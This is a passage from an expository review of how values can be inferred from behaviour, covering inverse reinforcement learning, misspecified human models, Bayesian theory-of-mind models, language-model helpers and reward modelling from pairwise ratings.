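| Learned, without either assumption | −4% to 3% |

Learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one, but the neural network was an imperfect planner. When the person planned perfectly, the learned planner reached 87% with known rewards, compared with 98% for an exact calculation. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning people's biases, at least with the methods of the time.

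For the perfect planner, the systems that used neither assumption learned almost nothing about what the person wanted (last row of the table), but they predicted what the person would do at least as well as the systems that started close to optimal. They predicted 63% and 72% of moves correctly on new grids, compared with 63% and 64% for the systems that started close to optimal. We would expect this from Christiano's argument.

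In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) largely overcame the technical difficulty by leaving out the planner. They trained a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using many examples of behaviour paired with the correct rewards. On Shah and colleagues' grids, it came close to the best possible score for every kind of simulated person. They also tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and place it somewhere. The demonstrations showed the arm reaching towards the target without picking anything up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards got 82% of the way to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards. Methods that imitated the demonstrations made no progress.

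The method can also handle behaviour that looks like the anti-greedy planner's. In a simpler task, some demonstrations always reached for the mirror image of the true target, and the network learned to reverse them. It could do this because the training examples included the true targets. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough examples and a suitable network, the method does as well on average as any method could given the same behaviour.

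This is the strongest of the replies, because knowing the rewards lets us distinguish someone who wants to lose from someone who plays badly. It relies on two normative assumptions. First, somebody has to say what people wanted in the training examples, which is easy for simulated arms and harder for people choosing careers. Second, people must behave in new tasks as they did in the training examples, including making the same kinds of mistakes. Shah and colleagues call their own version of this second assumption strong, since people probably have different biases in different tasks.

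Chess tournaments would be a good source of training examples, since almost everyone who enters one wants to win. A system trained on them could learn a lot about the mistakes players make. But if it were then shown a game that a woman lost to her nephew on purpose, it would wrongly infer that she had tried to win and played badly.

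## What happens when the model of the person is wrong?

A system that assumes every chess player wants to win will misread a woman who loses to her nephew on purpose, however many of her moves it sees. Observers can't always avoid errors of this kind. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that a complete account of how people's values lead to their behaviour would answer many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science. Outside very narrow domains, observers will always use a simpler model, so it matters a great deal whether a nearly correct model gives nearly correct values.

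### Why more data do not help

Steinhardt's example of a straight line fitted to a curve shows why a large data set doesn't protect against misspecification. If the curve is y = x², the best line for the points between x = 0 and x = 1 has a slope of 1, and the best line for the points between x = 2 and x = 3 has a slope of 5. Even a million points in each range would leave the two slopes that far apart. Steinhardt contrasts this with overfitting, where a model has so much freedom that it matches the random noise in a small data set. More data fixes overfitting because the noise averages out.

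His drinks example has the same structure. Suppose shoppers choose a cold drink over a hot one 88% of the time on warm days and 12% on cool days, and half of all days are warm. With b at 1, the cold drink's utility is about 2 higher than the hot drink's on warm days and about 2 lower on cool days. An observer whose records leave out the temperature sees that people choose cold drinks half the time, and infers that they don't care which they get. This observer will predict a typical year's sales correctly, and each extra year of records will make the estimate of a zero utility gap more precise. But the observer will also predict that 50% of shoppers will choose cold drinks in a heatwave, when the actual share will be 88%.

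An observer who attributes the taste for cold drinks to something else in the records, such as an open shop door, will wrongly expect customers to want cold drinks when the shopkeeper props the door open in January.

A commenter on Steinhardt's essay objected that a capable learner would not keep fitting a straight line to an obvious curve, but would try other shapes until one fitted. This objection holds when the misfit is visible, as it is with the curve and perhaps with the drinks, since sales vary more from day to day than a constant taste would allow. But some wrong models fit perfectly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* notes that the softmax model fits any behaviour in a single environment if every action sometimes occurs, so a learner would find no sign of misfit there even if the model were wrong.

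Steinhardt proposes a stricter test, which is to trust an inferred value only if it leads to good predictions in a wide range of situations, including ones that never happened. The drinks model would fail this test because it would predict badly in a heatwave. To pass, a model would have to be right about every part of a person's utility function that could affect their actions in any of those situations. Steinhardt admits that it is unclear how to train a system to pass, since we usually can't observe what people would have done in situations that didn't arise.

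Passing Steinhardt's test would not be enough either. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a treatment that always worked were available, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or thinks he would relapse anyway. The theory that Bob values smoking accurately predicts his behaviour in a wide range of imaginary situations. Most people would still hesitate to say that he values it, and would not want an assistant to offer him cigarettes at random moments. They base this judgement on what they know about addiction. Armstrong and Mindermann would call it a normative assumption, and Steinhardt's test can't supply it.

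### Misreading people with plans

In a simulation republished in 2018, Steinhardt and Evans showed how procrastination can cause errors in a standard model. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Doing it reduces her reward by 1 unit whichever day she chooses, and finishing earlier is very slightly better. A perfect chooser would do the task on the first day or never, since waiting gains nothing, but Alice waits until the last day.

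The first observer in the simulation assumed that Alice was a softmax chooser with an unknown amount of noise. It treated each day of waiting as evidence that she didn't care about the task, and after six days it was very confident that finishing was worth less to her than the effort. When she then finished, its estimate returned close to where it had started, because it could explain all nine days only by treating her behaviour as mostly noise. An assistant that relied on this observer might have cancelled the task on day six. If it had waited until day nine, it would have learned almost nothing about what she wanted.

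A second observer allowed for the possibility that Alice was a *hyperbolic discounter*, who gives extra weight to whatever happens immediately. In a common version, a cost or reward t days away counts for only 1/(1 + kt) of its full size. If k is 1, an hour of tedium tomorrow feels half as bad as an hour today. Each day Alice would rather work tomorrow, until the last day, when she has to compare the full effort with the reward. The second observer never became confident that Alice didn't care. But this observer did better only because psychologists had already documented procrastination and somebody had included it in the model.

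Long-term plans cause a similar problem even when the person makes no mistakes. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. An observer who thinks this worker enjoys boring tasks will predict 99% of the days correctly. A second observer, who understands the goal but wrongly expects the worker to rest on two of the days, will predict only 98% correctly. Anyone who picks the observer's model with the more accurate predictions will therefore pick the one that is wrong about the motive. If a shortcut to the goal appeared on day 50, the first observer would wrongly expect the worker to ignore it.

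Someone who understood the goal might also predict the details better, such as which parts of the task the worker takes most care over. Steinhardt and Evans accept that this is reasonable but draw a warning from the history of language technology. Linguists held that sentences have a tree-like structure, yet programs that treated language as a simple chain of words predicted the next word better than programs built around trees. Today's language models handle grammar very well without built-in trees, which suggests that a good enough predictor of people might also learn their goals without being designed to. But it might represent those goals somewhere other than in the variable its designers had labelled "reward".

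The available records make long-term plans especially hard to see. Online services usually have brief records of many people rather than long records of one person, and even long records omit most of what happens offline. A log might show a student reading course notes every evening but not the exam she passed or the job she got as a result.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) treats the worker's case as an example of a common pattern. People choose a car partly for how well it will age, and a dish partly for its effect on their health, so their choices reflect both what they like about an option and what they expect it to lead to. The paper proves that a standard reward-learning method, applied to such choices, learns a reward that mixes up the two, with potentially severe results. A system that made this mistake about the worker might keep finding boring tasks for her after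 she had reached her goal.

### Worse than not looking

To measure the error in an inference about a person's values, researchers need to know the true values, which they would also have to infer if they studied real people. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) therefore used simulated people in *Human irrationality*. A perfect planner calculates the value of a situation by adding the best available action's immediate reward to the discounted value of the situation it leads to. Chan and colleagues changed one part of this calculation at a time to produce eight kinds of flawed planner, including some that were short-sighted, some that were too optimistic about their luck, and some that gave losses more weight than gains.

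Observers who treated these people as softmax choosers did very badly. In some cases they would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep their prior beliefs. One short-sighted person in a small maze walked to a modest reward nearby because a larger one was too far away for them to plan for. A softmax observer would conclude that the near reward was almost as good as the far one.

The observers did not need a perfect model of the person to do much better. Knowing what kind of bias the person had was often enough, even with a wrong estimate of its strength. Observers who mistook one form of short-sightedness for another also did better than those who assumed softmax choice.

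Chan and colleagues found that flawed planners can reveal more about their values than perfect ones. For seven of the eight kinds of flaw, an observer who modeled the flaw correctly learned more from a planner with some degree of it than from a perfect planner. This can happen because perfect planners with different values often do the same thing. In a driving simulation, drivers who planned far enough ahead merged between two other cars however much they cared about speed. Among short-sighted drivers, those who cared a lot about speed went off the road to overtake the car in front, while the rest merged.

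With four possible sets of values, the far-sighted driver's behaviour revealed almost nothing about which set the driver had, while the most short-sighted driver's behaviour gave about as much information as the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. But the observer gains from a driver's short-sightedness only by modelling it precisely. Chan and colleagues knew exactly how short-sighted their drivers were because they had programmed them.

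### Small errors in the model

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small error in the model of a person can, in the worst case, produce a large error in the inferred values. For example, an observer might see someone pick 0.9 from the numbers between 0 and 1 and infer that they like high numbers. But the person actually likes low numbers, except for a very strong attraction to a tiny range around 0.9. That range is so narrow that they almost never pick from it, so the observer's model of how such people choose is almost perfect, yet the inference is about as wrong as it could be. Hong and colleagues prove that when the possible actions form a continuous range, one can construct a person like this for any set of recorded actions and any error in the model, however small.

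They don't expect to meet such people, whose oddities lie at exactly the points that the observer happens to record. Their more hopeful result is that, under certain conditions,

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D

where D measures how much the person's real choice probabilities differ from the model's, averaged over the situations the person actually gets into. The number c measures how quickly the fit gets worse as one moves away from the best-fitting reward. Halving D therefore halves the limit on the squared error. The main condition, *strong log-concavity*, roughly requires that raising the reward for chocolate never makes somebody who already prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. That sounds safe, but Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates it.

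They also tested the idea on real people. Ten volunteers played a game in which they had to land a spacecraft on a pad, and many crashed because they misjudged gravity. The researchers built a program that imitated the volunteers, then tried to infer the pad's position from the program's flights, using models that ranged from a near-perfect pilot to the imitation itself. The error shrank as the model got closer to the way people flew, with no sudden failures. This is encouraging, but the experiment had only one unknown number to recover, and few people's values can be described by a single number.

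### Which errors an observer can afford

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors in the model of a person don't affect the conclusions about that person's preferences when an observer has unlimited data from one environment. Which errors are harmless depends on the observer's model and on what the observer wants to know.

| The observer assumes | The observer wants to know | Errors that do no harm |
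|---|---|---|
| Softmax choice | Which policies are best | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often |
| Softmax choice | How all policies rank | A wrong value of b |
| Perfect choice | Which policies are best | None |

Under the first row, a person can depart from the softmax formula in many ways and the observer will still find the best policy. But this row excludes people whose mistakes are systematic, such as Alice, who took the worse option on eight days out of nine. The second row means that misjudging how noisy someone's choices are does not distort the ranking of their options.

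All three rows assume that the observer knows the person's discount factor and how the environment responds to actions. Without that knowledge, none of these guarantees holds. This surprised Skalse and Abate, because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. They expected that a small error would probably do little harm, but they later found in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) that even the smallest error can make the inferred reward function almost unrelated to the true one.

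Reward shaping shows how a small error in the assumed discount factor can matter. Suppose a woman always walks straight to work instead of going through a park, and an observer assumes that her discount factor is 0.99 when it is really 0.98. Her choice could mean that entering the park is worth −1 to her and leaving it one step later is worth 0, or that entering is worth 989 and leaving is worth −1,000. With a discount factor of 0.99, the second explanation also makes the detour worth 989 − 990 = −1, so the observer cannot tell the two apart. With her real discount factor, it makes the detour worth 989 − 980 = 9. An assistant that adopted the second explanation and planned with the correct discount factor would therefore send her through the park.

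The closer the two discount factors are, the larger these numbers must be, but the theorem does not limit their size. If we knew that every reward lay between −10 and 10, this kind of error could change the value of the detour by at most 0.1, so it could reverse only decisions that hardly mattered. Skalse and Abate's measure of error ignores the overall scale of rewards, so it counts such reversals in full.

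Misjudging how the environment responds has a similar effect. The person who went to a café with live music on half its evenings could have valued music at −96 and quiet at 100, which averages to 2. If the café really had music on 51% of evenings, those values would average 0.04.

The same 2024 paper proves that small errors in the observed behaviour can also reverse the conclusion. In the simplest case, a diner orders soup 50.1% of the time and salad otherwise, but a slightly inaccurate record puts the soup figure at 49.9%, which implies that the diner prefers salad. This mistake does little harm because the diner barely cares which dish they get. But ruling out people who barely care about anything does not remove the problem, because shaping can make a reward function arbitrarily large without changing any choice.

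These results seem to contradict a proof by Hong and colleagues that a wrong discount factor changes the model's predictions at most in proportion to the size of the error, and so has a limited effect on the inferred reward. The results differ because Hong and colleagues assume that the data single out one reward function. That assumption excludes the case of the woman who values entering the park at 989, and Skalse and Abate object that it is false in most real cases. They also object to measuring error by the distance between two sets of numbers, because two reward functions can be very close by that measure and still rank all policies in opposite orders.

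Both objections seem right, and the limit that Hong and colleagues prove can also be very loose. With two actions, rewards no larger than 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, their formula allows D as high as 200. For comparison, D is about 0.1 when a diner orders soup 73% of the time and the model predicts 50%. But Skalse and Abate's worst cases depend on people with values that nobody would believe anyone has, like the person who would be happiest if someone imposed a painful death on her. If we can use background knowledge to rule out such people, a nearly correct model will often be good enough.

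### Newer guarantees

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) specifies more exactly which errors are tolerable when a learner watches an expert under varied conditions and then has to act under new ones. If the expert is slightly mistaken about the objective, or noisier than the learner assumes, the learner eventually does as well in new conditions as the expert would. This requires that a single reward function, close to the true one, explain the expert's behavior under all the conditions. A driver who slightly overrates speed might meet that requirement, but Alice probably wouldn't, because a reward low enough to explain her eight days of waiting would not explain why she finished.

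*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) considers people who cannot see everything that matters to their choice, and splits the error in the inferred reward into two parts. One comes from having a limited number of comparisons, and the other from the learner's inaccurate model of what these people would believe. Collecting more comparisons reduces only the first part. As with the drinks, a company could gather millions of choices and still need a better model to remove the remaining error.

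Even a small remaining error can grow once a system starts to act on what it has inferred. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) treats a learned reward as a mixture of what people really find acceptable and some irrelevant feature that happened to go with it in the data. Suppose a meal service learns a reward that is 70% how often people enjoy a meal and 30% whether it has a glossy photograph. It has three kinds of meal:

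| Meal | Share of current suggestions | How often people enjoy it | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, plain photograph | 85% | 90% | 0.63 |
| Poor, plain photograph | 10% | 10% | 0.07 |
| Fair, glossy photograph | 5% | 60% | 0.72 |

The learned reward correctly ranks good and fair meals above poor ones. Its only error is to rank fair meals with glossy photographs above good meals. Since glossy meals make up only one suggestion in twenty, the learned reward would still predict most of the customers' past choices well. Customers now enjoy about 80% of the meals suggested. If the service suggests only the meals with the highest learned reward, every meal will have a glossy photograph and customers will enjoy 60% of them.

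## How do people infer one another's values, and can machines do the same?

Lena's friends saw her refuse cigarettes at home and accept them at parties, and concluded that she wants to stop smoking. Most people would probably agree. People routinely infer each other's aims from a few observations, which seems to contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that even a complete record of someone's behaviour is compatible with any set of values.

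But the proof assumes an observer who has only the record. Lena's friends also make normative assumptions about what people tend to want and how they tend to go wrong. Psychologists call the ability to infer what others believe and want *theory of mind*. The leading account of this ability makes these assumptions explicit, so we can see how much they contribute to the inference.

### Working backwards from an action

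According to the *Bayesian inverse planning* account, an observer assumes that people act sensibly given what they believe and want. The observer works out how likely an action would be under each combination of beliefs and desires, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each combination is given the action.

Suppose a neighbour sees the café walker set off down the street to the closed café. Before this, the neighbour thought the walker was equally likely to want coffee or just a stroll, and 80% likely to believe the café was open.

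| What the walker wants and believes | Probability beforehand | Chance of taking this street | Product | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, thinks the café is open | 40% | 90% | 0.36 | 69% |
| Coffee, thinks it is closed | 10% | 10% | 0.01 | 2% |
| A stroll, thinks it is open | 40% | 30% | 0.12 | 23% |
| A stroll, thinks it is closed | 10% | 30% | 0.03 | 6% |

The products add up to 0.52, and dividing each by 0.52 gives the last column, which statisticians call the *posterior*. The neighbour now thinks there is a 71% chance that the walker wants coffee and a 92% chance that the walker believes the café is open. An observer who assumed that the walker knew it was closed would use only the second and fourth rows and put the chance that the walker wants coffee at 25%.

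The numbers in the second column come from what the neighbour already thinks about people, and those in the third come from a choice model. Neither set comes from watching the walk. The neighbour also left out a row for somebody who hates coffee and always does the opposite of what they want. People can infer each other's desires because they rarely consider such possibilities.

Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, review experiments in which adults, children and even infants considered both what others wanted and how much effort getting it would take. Some psychologists conclude that people assume others maximise utility, a theory they call the *naïve utility calculus*. But Ho and Griffiths also note that psychologists have documented departures from utility maximisation since the 1970s. People may therefore use a misspecified model to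 infer one another's values, although some evidence suggests that they also allow for others' poor planning.

### A doughnut shop on the way to lunch

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) studied how people interpret the choices of someone who may be misinformed or tempted. They drew maps with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. In the first scenario, a man takes the shortest route to the café but stops at a doughnut shop on the way, although the other branch was closer to where he started. In the second, he reaches the café by a longer route that does not pass that doughnut shop.

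Temptation could explain both walks. Like Alice, who put off her paper for eight days, the man may be a hyperbolic discounter. Suppose a doughnut gives him a reward of 6 on arrival, a café meal gives him 10 one step after arrival, and k is 1. When the doughnut shop is ten steps away and the café thirteen, the doughnut counts for 6/11, or about 0.55, and the meal for 10/15, or about 0.67, so he heads for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut counts for 6 and the meal for only 2, so he goes in. A *naive* planner does not foresee this change, while a *sophisticated* planner does and takes the longer route.

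An observer who knew everything except the value of the meal could infer from the naive planner's walk that this value was between about 8 and 30. If the meal were worth less, the planner would not have headed for the café, and if it were worth more, he would have walked past the doughnuts.

The algorithm that Evans and colleagues built had to infer much more than this. It modeled many possible people, who differed in their tastes, their beliefs about which places were open, how steeply they discounted the future, whether they foresaw their own temptations, and how noisy their choices were. It started with uniform probabilities, calculated how likely each person was to take the observed path, and updated the probabilities using Bayes' rule. It could find several explanations for one walk. If the noodle shop was closed, for example, the man on the longer route may have been avoiding doughnuts,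 or he may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed.

Evans and colleagues then asked people to interpret the same walks. In the first experiment, 120 people learned that the man knew the area and saw that he had gone to the café twice before. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of the first walk and avoiding temptation as the best of the second, ahead of explanations such as a wish for variety.

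In the second experiment, 71 people without that background wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. For example, the man might not have known that the nearer doughnut shop was open, or he might have liked the other branch better. The algorithm and the participants had the same top three explanations for each walk. The algorithm also gave temptation a lower score, because it fits the walks only if the values of the meal and the doughnut fall within a narrow range.

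In the third experiment, 50 people saw the man eat at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once, by the longer route. An algorithm that did not account for temptation inferred that he preferred doughnuts. The full algorithm gave a 59% probability that he preferred the café, and 54% of the participants thought he did.

This suggests that many people do more than count choices, but the match between 59% and 54% is less impressive than it looks. The margin of error on the participants' figure was 7 percentage points, so they may have been evenly split. The two figures also measure different things, the first a degree of confidence and the second a share of participants. If every participant had been 59% confident that the man preferred the café, all of them would have picked it, but nearly half did not.

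### Reading a stranger's generosity

*Inferring Hidden Motives* applies the same approach to how people weigh their own interests against a stranger's. In its experiments, a chooser picks between two pairs of payoffs, such as 4 points for herself and 1 for the stranger, or 3 points each. If she picks 3 each, she may care about the stranger, or she may dislike being ahead. A later choice can help distinguish these motives. If she gets 2 points either way and can give the stranger 2 or 5, concern for the stranger favours 5 and a dislike of unequal payoffs favours 2. In the model, an observer starts with probabilities for the possible weights of each motive and updates them after every choice.

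In the first experiment, 83 people watched four computer-controlled players and predicted what they would choose next. The researchers compared models of how these people made their predictions. A model that tracked each player's motives on a fine scale had a total error of 5,811. The best of more than 15,000 models that sorted players into a few types, such as "selfish" or "competitive", had an error of about 8,470. The claim that people read motives on a fine scale is therefore mainly about how observers think, and this comparison does not show that they read those motives correctly.

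Simulations tested how well the method could recover a chooser's values from 60 choices. With one unknown number, the correlation between the true and recovered numbers was 0.97. With seven, as in the model that best fitted real people, the correlation averaged 0.63. It was 0.86 for the weight on the stranger's payoff, 0.60 for the dislike of being ahead, and below 0.4 for two of the three numbers describing how strongly choosers responded to larger amounts.

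Even this success depends on strong assumptions. The simulated choosers followed exactly the softmax rule and the utility function that the method assumed. Choosers could see both players' payoffs, so they could not be mistaken about what each option would bring. The model also assumes that only the payoffs matter, but the 73 students in the second experiment knew that they might meet the same partner again, which probably affected their choices. The researchers compared 526 utility functions and used the one that best fitted the students as a group. When they allowed a second function, it described 37 of the 73 students better.

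The model also has to treat any consistent mistake as a value. It gave about one student in nine a negative weight on their own payoff, which the paper describes as masochism or self-sacrifice. The students had eight seconds for each choice, so some may have misunderstood the display. The model assumes softmax choice, which never makes the worse of two options more likely than the better one, so it could not represent a student who wanted points and kept making the same error.

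### Values that follow from other values

Even a perfect reading of someone's choices would leave out the values that those choices don't involve. De Font-Reaulx argues that an observer can infer many of these from values that are already known. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is highly confident that the cousin would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. He doesn't need to know how the cousin behaves around scorpions, because he can assume that the cousin cares about staying healthy and believes that scorpions sting.

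His formula for the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of Impact(o, x) over every outcome x that o affects

where r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake. The impact on x is the difference that o makes to the probability of x, multiplied by how much better x is than its absence. Suppose Miriam thinks a flu shot would cut her risk of flu from 10% to 4%, and avoiding flu is worth 100 to her. The impact is 0.06 × 100, so being vaccinated is worth 6 to her even if she sees nothing good in it for its own sake. If she found out that she was immune, it would be worth nothing. An observer who had attached a reward of 6 to the vaccination itself would expect her to get the shot anyway.

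One could also predict people's values statistically, as music services do when they recommend songs that similar listeners enjoyed. De Font-Reaulx doubts that this would work for highly personal situations or for events that have never happened. Nobody has a record of how people reacted to an unprecedented catastrophe, but we can easily infer that they would hate one that killed their families.

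This seems right, within limits, and it answers part of the worry about values that choices don't reveal. It works best for reasoning from ends to means, and we need to know what the person believes. Reasoning from means to ends is still ambiguous, since Miriam might have got the shot because her employer required it, or to protect her grandmother. The chain also has to end in things that she values for their own sake. Knowing how much Macron's cousin cares about health tells us little about how much they care about the happiness of strangers. The scorpion is an easy case because almost everybody wants to stay healthy, whereas people differ much more over how much pleasure they would give up for their health.

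### Can language models supply the assumptions?

A machine that used Bayesian inverse planning would need the second and third columns of the neighbour's table for every situation it might meet, and nobody could write all of them down. But language models have learned from an enormous amount of text in which people describe, explain and criticise what others do. Armstrong himself has suggested that these models could provide the missing normative assumptions.

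*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses OpenAI's model GPT-4o to infer what a person believes or wants from their actions. The program prompts the model to suggest a few possible beliefs or goals and to estimate how likely the person's actions would be under each. It then does the Bayesian calculation, and if the answer is too uncertain, it considers more of the person's beliefs and goals or looks further back in the story. In one story, a florist called Kavya sees some fresh roses, a monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts to make a bouquet with them. The program first gave a 50% chance that she believed the roses were fresh. It then took into account her goal and the fact that she had started the bouquet, which she was unlikely to have done if she had known about the damage.

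Across five sets of test questions, the program answered 81% correctly, compared with 63% for GPT-4o alone. The language model evidently contained a lot of information about people that it did not use well without the added structure. The program still made mistakes, sometimes because the language model generated irrelevant explanations or wrongly estimated how likely similar ones were. The people who designed the tests also decided which answers were correct, so a high score shows that the program's answers match their assumptions about how people think.

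A better test would measure whether a machine can help somebody whose goal the experimenters know. In *MindZero*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to watch a person, infer the person's goal and help before being asked. They rewarded a model for suggesting goals that made the person's actions likely. This reward alone would favor overly broad goals, because a goal that includes every object in the kitchen makes picking up any of them likely. So in the household tasks, another language model judged whether each suggested goal was plausible, and gave a low score to goals such as putting an apple in the dishwasher.

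They measured how much faster a simulated person finished a task with help:

| Helper | Moving blocks on a grid | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 17.7% |
| Best small model after training | 24.5% | 19.1% |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash were no use on the grid because their guesses about the goal kept changing, so the helper kept changing direction. They had to answer without extended reasoning because the helper needed to act in real time, and OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models. In a trial of the household tasks with 12 real people, participants were 23.4% faster with Gemini 3 Flash and 19.7% faster with a small trained model. The difference between the two models could easily be due to chance.

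The plausibility judgements mattered less than one might expect. Without them, the best small model still made the simulated person 17% faster in the household tasks. When it could suggest only one goal at a time, the figure fell to 10.3%, probably because it settled on a goal too early. This supports the optimists, since general knowledge about kitchens and the ability to stay uncertain about the person's goal were enough for useful help. But helping someone lay a table is very different from deciding whether Lena enjoys smoking at parties.

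When a language model infers people's values, it matters whether it applies the same assumptions from one situation to the next. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tests this with two sets of stories that have the same logical structure. In one, a character can take fruit from a nearby box or from a basket 50 steps away, and in the other, the character can see a film in 5 minutes or wait 90 minutes for another. A character who walks to the basket because he thinks the box holds only oranges probably dislikes oranges, and by the same logic, one who waits for the later film because he thinks the earlier one is a romance probably dislikes romances.

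GPT-4o predicted the characters' actions well. In both sets of stories, its predictions were closer to those of a model of human reasoning than to those of simpler models that ignored beliefs, desires or effort. Its inferences about what the characters believed had a correlation of 0.78 between the two sets, but its inferences about what they wanted had a correlation of only 0.18. Some difference would be reasonable, because waiting an extra 85 minutes is stronger evidence of dislike than walking 50 steps, but the answers should still have risen and fallen together. GPT-4o was also inconsistent within each set, sometimes explaining an action by a desire that, according to its own predictions, would have led to a different action.

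These results are from November 2024 and cover one model, so they do not show what current models can do. The gap between predicting and inferring is still worth testing for in newer models. GPT-5.4 succeeded in guessing which lives people would prefer, but that was also a test of prediction, so it does not show whether the gap remains.

### Agreement and accuracy

If a hundred people watch the chess player lose to her nephew, most may wrongly agree that she tried to win, because they share the assumption that people play to win. Adding a language model as another judge would not help much, because it learned its assumptions from text written by similar people. Evans and colleagues used human judgement as the standard for their algorithm because they thought people were experts in simple, familiar situations, but they also made finding a different standard a priority for future work.

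There are reasons to think the shared assumptions are often right. People who constantly misread their friends would buy unwelcome presents and start needless quarrels, and would have some chance to learn from these mistakes. People also help others to read them. In one experiment that Ho and Griffiths describe, participants crossed a grid of coloured tiles and lost points for stepping on certain colours. Some participants only had to reach the goal, while others also had to show an observer which colours were safe. A standard inverse reinforcement learning program estimated the value of the tiles better from the second group's routes. Records of behaviour lack this advantage when people are not trying to show anyone what they want, as with most purchases.

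The students in *Inferring Hidden Motives* provide a rare direct check, because they took turns at choosing and at predicting what others would choose. The researchers estimated both the students' own motives and the motives that they expected in others before seeing them choose:

| Average weight on | Students' own choices | What they expected of others |
|---|---|---|
| Their own payoff | 0.68 | 0.46 |
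| The other person's payoff | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Avoiding being behind | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Avoiding being ahead | 0.26 | −0.04 |

The students rightly expected others to care most about themselves. But they also expected others to mind being behind more than being ahead, when in fact the students minded being ahead more. The comparison is rough because the fitted models also differ in how strongly people respond to larger amounts, and because the students' own weights are inferences that depend on the method's assumptions. Still, it suggests that people can share an expectation about each other's motives that does not match how they choose.

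The household trial did not have this problem, because the experimenters had assigned the participants their goals and could check whether the helper had found the right one. Nobody assigned Lena her attitude to smoking, so her friends have no known answer to check against. They can compare their reading with what she says and does next, but they will have to interpret that too.

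## What do ratings of AI answers reveal about the people who give them?

Companies that make AI systems also infer what people want from choices, many of which are ratings. A rater reads a question and two answers from a language model, and picks the better one. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes the standard way to use these ratings. Developers first train the language model to imitate good answers. They then use the ratings to train a *reward model*, a second network that gives every answer a score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score highly, with a penalty for changing it too much. Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative, adjusts the language model on the ratings without a separate reward model, but makes the same assumption about how people choose.

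### The Bradley-Terry formula

The *Bradley-Terry* formula assumes that raters follow softmax choice, with b fixed at 1 and the scores of the two answers in place of utilities. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If raters pick answer A over answer B 73% of the time, A's score ends up about 1 higher than B's.

The scores are latent variables. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the model behind the formula, which is the economists' version of softmax choice. In this model, raters add random noise to each answer's score and pick the answer with the higher total. The noise is drawn independently for each answer from the same distribution.

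These are strong assumptions. Each answer has a single score, which all raters share. The noise is equally large for every answer, whether it is a joke that half the raters love and half hate or a plain statement of fact. The formula also does not allow ties, and *TODO* (2024) points out that direct preference optimization in its usual form cannot learn from them. Finally, the scores put all the answers in one order. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 88% of the time. But raters may prefer A to B because it is more accurate, B to C because it is clearer, and C to A because it is shorter.

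Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, examine what preference learning can recover without these assumptions. Enough data will show how often raters pick one answer over the other for each question and pair of answers they compared. If no set of scores can reproduce these frequencies, training finds the scores that come closest, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data.

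A reward model's scores can depend on which pairs of answers the developers chose to compare. Suppose raters prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 73% of the time. If they compare all three pairs equally often, the answers get equal scores. If they compare A with B ten times as often as each of the other pairs, the best-fitting scores are about 0.42 for A, 0 for C and −0.42 for B. The reward model then ranks A above C, although raters usually prefer C to A.

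The Bradley-Terry formula can also fit perfectly when nobody has rated anything. Suppose a developer builds a data set by labelling a strong model's answers as winners and a weak model's answers to the same questions as losers. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the formula is exactly right for such data if the two models generate their answers independently. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the strong model's probability of giving it divided by the weak model's. So a good fit is not evidence that the scores measure what somebody values.

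### What is the rater comparing?

Some AI systems act over many steps, and raters compare short clips of what they do. Developers usually assume that raters prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, think this is often wrong. In one of their examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In another clip, a car about to crash ends up with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would prefer the second.

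Knox and colleagues propose that raters compare *regret*, which measures how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best that was possible. When actions have certain results, the regret of a clip is

value of the starting position − (reward during the clip + value of the final position)

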